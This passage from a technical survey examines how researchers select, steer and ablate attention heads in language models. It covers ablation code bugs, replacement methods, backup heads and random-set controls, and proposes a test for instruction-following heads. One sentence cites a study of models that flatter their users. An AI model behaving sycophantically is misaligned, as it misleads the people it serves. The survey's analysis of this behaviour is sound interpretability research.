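| No commas | 705 | 0 | 95 | 29 | 0 |
| Ends with a question | 643 | 16 | 94 | 9 | 15.5 |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 650 | 0 | 97.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the fixed ending, 650 heads had perfect probes, but steering the selected heads never worked. No other steering method produced the ending in any of the three models either, so this case doesn't count against heads in particular. A fixed vector may be unable to convey both an exact sentence and when to write it. The lowercase requirement is more informative because another steering method did work. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the residual stream made 85 per cent of answers succeed, but steering the 48 selected heads never produced lowercase text in any of the three models.

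Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes may have picked up superficial cues, such as the wording of the instruction. With 745 heads tied for first place, the choice of 48 also depended on how the researchers broke the tie. The failure is therefore mainly evidence against using probes to choose heads. Heads chosen by patching might still have worked, but the benchmark did not include a version with such heads or with random ones.

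The set-up is also an unusually hard test for attention heads because the prompt contains no instruction. A head that helps the model follow instructions by carrying information from the instruction span has nothing to carry. PASTA and the other attention steering methods avoid this problem by leaving the instruction in the prompt and strengthening its effect.

No one has yet repeated Wang and Veitch's comparison for instruction following. A useful version would compare a group of heads chosen by patching with a group drawn at random from the same layers. Researchers would train the best edit for each group on a requirement such as lowercase text, then measure how often the model complies and how much the quality of its answers drops.

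## What does removing a head prove?

Unlike a trained edit, removing a head gives the model no new way to produce a behaviour. If the behaviour disappears when the head is removed, that suggests the model needed the head. But it may not have, and the simplest reason is that the code removed something other than the head.

### Code that removes the wrong thing

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in an existing program for ablating heads and measured its effect in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each layer puts the results of its 12 heads in one list, and the output matrix *W<sub>O</sub>* then mixes them. Each twelfth of the list belongs to one head before the mixing, but the program zeroed a twelfth afterwards, when any number in the list can contain something from all 12 heads.

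Suppose a layer has two heads with results of 3 and 1, and *W<sub>O</sub>* turns them into their sum and difference, (4, 2). The correct way to remove the first head is to zero its result before this mixing, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 2), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt gives four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. The correlation between the two versions' damage scores was only 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. A ranking from the faulty code is therefore almost useless for identifying which heads matter. Huang's corrected program includes automatic tests to check that only the chosen head's numbers go to zero and that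 the output returns to normal when the edit is off.

Removing a head also differs from rescaling its direct contribution to the final token scores, because rescaling leaves later layers unchanged. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both procedures and distinguishes between them.

### Zero, average or another prompt's output

Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual input to later layers rather than from losing the head's contribution. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts, reduces this problem. Resampled ablation goes further by using the head's output on another prompt, chosen at random.

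Suppose a head's output, simplified to two numbers, is (5, 2) when the prompt asks for French and (5, −2) when it asks for German. Zeroing removes both the constant 5 and the signal about the language. If both languages are equally common, mean ablation gives (5, 0), which keeps the constant, though the head never outputs (5, 0) on a real prompt. Resampling always gives an output the head produces on real prompts, but when the prompt asks for French, half the time it pushes the model towards German. This can do more damage than removing the information about the language.

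Erramilli (2026) compared zeroing heads with mean ablation in Qwen2.5-7B as part of *ObserverBench*, a benchmark for testing whether estimates of a model's internal workings lead to good decisions about how to edit it. Each prompt lists pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats one of the letters. The table shows how far the model's preference for the right colour over the other two fell, in logits, when Erramilli removed eight selected heads or eight control heads.

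| Replacement | Selected heads | Control heads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 3.454 | 0.170 | 20 |
| Zero | 4.080 | 0.528 | 8 |

The selected heads matter under both methods. But removing the control heads did three times as much damage with zeroing as with the other method, so some of the damage from zeroing probably has little to do with copying.

Mean ablation was less useful in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason. Performance fell from about 60 to about 50 whether the researchers averaged the outputs of a set of reasoning heads or those of a comparison set from the base model. They used zeroing instead, and they treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them. That is a fair reading, but choosing the replacement that best separates two groups could exaggerate the difference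 between them, so it is safer to report the results of both methods. Huang used only zeroing, and both Huang and *Thinking Sparks!* leave resampling to later work.

### When other heads take over

A head may contribute to a model's output even if removing it causes only a small drop in performance, because other heads can compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. The best-studied example is a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads help produce the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changes this by only 0.28, or 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensate.

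Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also removed the three heads while keeping the backups' outputs fixed at their values from the intact model. The margin then fell sharply, so the repair depends on the backups changing their outputs.

To find such backups, they measure how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone:

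$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S\ \text{removed}) - E(u \mid S\ \text{present})$$

Here *S* is the set of main heads, and *E* is the size of the change in the model's output when head *u* is also removed. If removing a head changes the output by 0.02 in the intact model and by 0.30 after the main heads are removed, its growth is 0.28. A head whose removal has the same effect in both cases has a growth of zero, even if that effect is large.

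This score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. Ordinary removal of one head at a time reached 0.603, and the best other score from the intact model reached 0.665. To test whether any equally harmful removal would work as well, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

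The method requires a correct set of main heads to start from, and its list of backups contains errors. Its average precision, a stricter measure based on how many of the top-ranked heads are real backups, was 0.557 out of 1. Some self-repair also does not come from backup heads. Removing a head's output changes the length of the residual stream vector, and the rescaling before the next layer can then magnify what is left.

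*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests sets of heads with both ablation and patching, because other components can preserve an answer after ablation.

### Turning a head down instead of off

Compensation also means that the effect of weakening a head may not reliably predict the effect of removing it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a backup starts working only when the head's output falls below half its normal strength. At half strength, the score drops by 0.5. If the backup supplies 0.9 once the head is gone, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.1. Weakening a head can also understate the effect of removing it. If later layers still pick up the signal at half strength, weakening the head does no harm, but removing it does.

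Gradients estimate the effect of removing a head by extrapolating from an even smaller change. *Characterize Then Distill* computed these estimates for each of 1,600 heads and found that they agreed only moderately with real ablations. It used gradients only to shortlist about 40 heads at each decision, then removed those heads to measure their effects.

### Scores that cannot show the damage

GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of Huang's copying prompts right and none of a set of simple additions, so removing heads cannot lower its accuracy on the additions. Accuracy on copying falls only if the model's answers change, so it doesn't measure smaller losses of confidence. If the probability of the right word drops from 0.90 to 0.55, that word is still the model's first choice and accuracy stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.49. Huang therefore used log-probabilities to select and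 test heads.

In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a model with 160 million parameters had to choose between two names. Replacing one head's output with its average cut the difference between the names' logits from 3.790 to 1.131, a loss of 70 per cent, but the model still chose the right name 77.7 per cent of the time. In a model with 410 million parameters, the same kind of replacement cut the difference by 57 per cent and left accuracy at 90.0 per cent.

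A score can also reach its floor during the experiment. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) sorted heads into three roles by their attention patterns and removed the top heads in each role. The models had to judge whether logical statements were true or false. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 60.2 to about 55 per cent whichever role the researchers targeted, and it was still 55.2 per cent with 64 heads removed. This suggests that the model was giving the same answer to nearly every question. If so, the experiment can't show which role matters most. In the Qwen3 models, where accuracy could fall further, the roles had different effects.

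Averages over prompts hide information too. Erramilli tested how to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2 small to reduce its preference for the right name (the margin) by a set amount. Even choosing with perfect knowledge of each option's average effect found the best option in only 3 of 30 cases, because the effects varied so much between prompts. For example, removing either of two sets of heads can lower the margin by 1 on average, even if one removal lowers it by 1 on every prompt and the other lowers it by 2 on half of them and doesn't change it on the rest.

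### How much harm would other heads do?

Even a large drop in accuracy means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other heads. In the same logic experiment, removing eight heads with a chosen role cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 99.4 per cent to less than half. But Chen and colleagues report that removing random heads with no assigned role also caused severe damage, and they describe the model as globally sensitive.

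Reversing random heads did no such harm to Mistral 7B on another task. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that help the model name countries when it answers trivia questions. They reversed the sign of each selected head's output, which changes the residual stream twice as much as removing the head does. Reversing eight heads clearly lowered scores on questions about countries and had a smaller effect on other questions. Ten random sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers, had no significant effect. A model's sensitivity to random damage therefore seems to depend on the task, so each task needs its own control.

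Basile and colleagues also tested heads they had chosen with a version of direct logit attribution. Reversing these heads harmed performance equally on questions about countries and on other questions, which showed that the heads were not specific to countries. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would have confirmed that these heads matter, but it would not have revealed this.

### Five heads that replicated

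Huang combined several of these controls. Huang used 100 copying prompts to choose the five heads whose removal did the most damage, then tested those heads on another 100 prompts to guard against heads that had scored well by luck. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 more from the same layers as the selected heads.

On the fresh prompts, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the 2,000 control sets matched the selected five.

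The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Huang subtracted the damage on additions from the damage on copying and got a difference of 0.139 for the selected heads. About 8 per cent of random sets had a difference at least as large. With 500 prompts instead of 200, the difference for the selected heads shrank to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this test.

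Another reason for caution is that three of the five heads are in GPT-2's first layer. An induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer, so these three can't be induction heads, even though the task is a typical one for induction. They may prepare the input for many tasks. Addition is also a poor comparison, because GPT-2 small can't do it. Testing a task that the model does well would show more clearly whether removing the heads harms other abilities.

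For both the selected and the control sets, Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged the effects. The results therefore don't show what happens when all five are removed together, and they would underestimate the importance of any head whose role another head can take over.

### Matching the controls more closely

To select the copying heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli ranks all 784 heads by how much more they attend to the right colour than to the wrong ones, then removes each of the top 32 on new prompts. The procedure keeps heads whose removal does reliably large damage, with at most two per layer, which leaves eight heads in six layers. Erramilli then tests these eight against the control heads on a third set of 256 prompts.

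Each control head comes from the same layer as the selected head and shares its keys and values. Erramilli matched the controls on attention pattern and on the length of their output, without looking at what happened when they were removed. These controls rule out more explanations than heads drawn at random from the whole model would, but only seven heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B, so the closest match may not be very close. Erramilli also used only one control set.

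Selecting heads by their attention patterns can miss important ones. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, the head whose removal had the most specific effect on sycophancy did not stand out on any of six measures, most of them based on attention patterns.

The result for the eight heads applies only to prompts on which the model already preferred the right colour by a clear margin, about 85 per cent of the total. On unfiltered prompts, the model produced the right colour as its next token only 24 per cent of the time. The heads therefore support a preference for the right colour among three options, which is a weaker ability than completing the task.

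*Characterize Then Distill* also tests its procedure for selecting heads. The procedure subtracts a head's importance at neutral comparison points from its importance at the decision under study. When the same procedure is run on two halves of the neutral points, where there should be nothing to find, it selects no heads. If it had selected some, it would probably produce false discoveries in the real experiment too.

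### Up to 250 random sets

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made the most thorough comparison with random heads. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, by their attention to the part of an image that a question asks about. Varying the wording of the question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured gave 12 sets of 100 heads, each about 9 per cent of the model's total.

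To test whether the model depends on a set of heads, the researchers stopped the heads in that set from attending to the image. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the image, then subtracted the drop that occurred when the image was unrelated to any of the options. This is milder than ablation because the heads can still attend to the text.

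Kadir and Sonntag chose two sets of heads by measuring attention from the words of requests such as "Find the truck." Masking these sets lowered the probability by 0.116 and 0.126, compared with averages of 0.002 and −0.001 for 250 random sets from the same layers. Masking sets they had built to cause general damage lowered it by at most 0.025. Masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall raised it by 0.002, so heavy attention to an image doesn't mean the model needs the head to answer questions about it.

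The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If a selected set beats all *R* random sets, its *p*-value is 1/(*R* + 1), the smallest possible. With 20 random sets, that is 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets, so they had to multiply this value by 12, which gives 0.57 and is no evidence. With 250 random sets, the adjusted value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

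The effect also depends on where attention is masked. Masking one of the two sets only at the question and the answer options lowered the probability by 0.140, but masking the same set only at the last token had no effect. Many of the scores for instruction-following heads come from the last token, and an experimenter who intervened only there would have concluded that these heads did nothing.

Kadir and Sonntag also steered each set towards the part of the image that held the right answer, or towards a wrong part. None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set with the largest masking effect scored 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a set of heads with only one random set could make it look much better or much worse than random.

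This fits the finding that trained edits can work at random heads, but the edit here was a simple change of attention, like PASTA's. It forced nearly all of a head's attention onto one region, which is much stronger than PASTA's usual setting. In a small trial with weaker steering, several selected sets seemed to do better than random ones, so the result may not apply to PASTA.

### Reasoning heads

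Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used patching and removal to study how models choose the next step in a logical argument. For each kind of decision, they patched about 3 per cent of the heads at the token just before the decision. On newly generated problems, this restored nearly all of the correct behaviour when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and 60 to 85 per cent when it was deciding whether to stop adding facts.

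They then zeroed about 3 per cent of the heads throughout the prompt and the answer, choosing heads from all three kinds of decision. The share of correct reasoning steps fell almost to zero in the models they tested. Zeroing random heads did much less harm, even when those heads came from the same layers, though each kind of random selection was drawn only three times. Scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell less than reasoning did, but the drop was not negligible. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing itself may have caused part of the damage.

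The models still wrote their answers in the format shown in the examples, even though the reasoning no longer made sense. Copying a format and reasoning correctly therefore seem to depend at least partly on different heads. The damage would not have shown up in a study of instruction following that scored only the format.

### A test for instruction-following heads

These results suggest how to test a claim that a small set of heads makes a model follow instructions:

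1. Choose several kinds of instruction, such as writing in lowercase or answering in one sentence. Pair each prompt with one of similar length that lacks the instruction.
2. Measure compliance in two ways, as the share of whole responses that comply and as the log-probability of a compliant response.
3. Select heads by patching on some instructions, and keep other wordings and other kinds of instruction for the final test.
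4. Remove the selected heads together, at every token, with zero, mean and resampled replacements. Check that the code changes only those heads.
5. Look for backup heads by repeating the search after the selected heads are gone.
6. Compare the damage with at least 250 random sets from the same layers, matched for attention to the instruction span and length of output.
7. Give the model the same questions without the instruction, and check whether removing the heads makes those answers worse.

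The last step distinguishes a loss of compliance from general damage. If removing the heads cuts compliance from 95 to 30 per cent but correct answers only from 80 to 78 per cent, the heads matter mainly for following the instruction. If correct answers also drop to 30 per cent, the heads may just be needed to write sensible text.

To show that the heads are also sufficient, researchers would copy the heads' outputs from a prompt with the instruction into one without it, much as Davidson and colleagues did with function vectors.

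*Instruction Anchor*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, comes closest to the removal test. It zeroed 40 heads, compared this with zeroing 40 random heads, and used IFEval to check the effect on other instructions. But it studied only instructions about whether to trust an image or a text. Izawa and colleagues zeroed heads that control style, and also used random heads for comparison and tested with IFEval. *Causal Head Gating* tested its gates on a task not used to fit them. PASTA and V-Steer changed attention weights or values without removing any heads, so their main results don't show whether a model needs the heads they selected.

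Work on instruction following seems to lack a search for backup heads and a comparison with hundreds of closely matched random sets. Both are feasible on open models. Testing 250 random sets on 200 prompts takes 50,000 runs for each type of replacement. That is about half as many as ablating every head of a 1,024-head model separately on 100 prompts, although each run would be slower if the model had to generate full responses.
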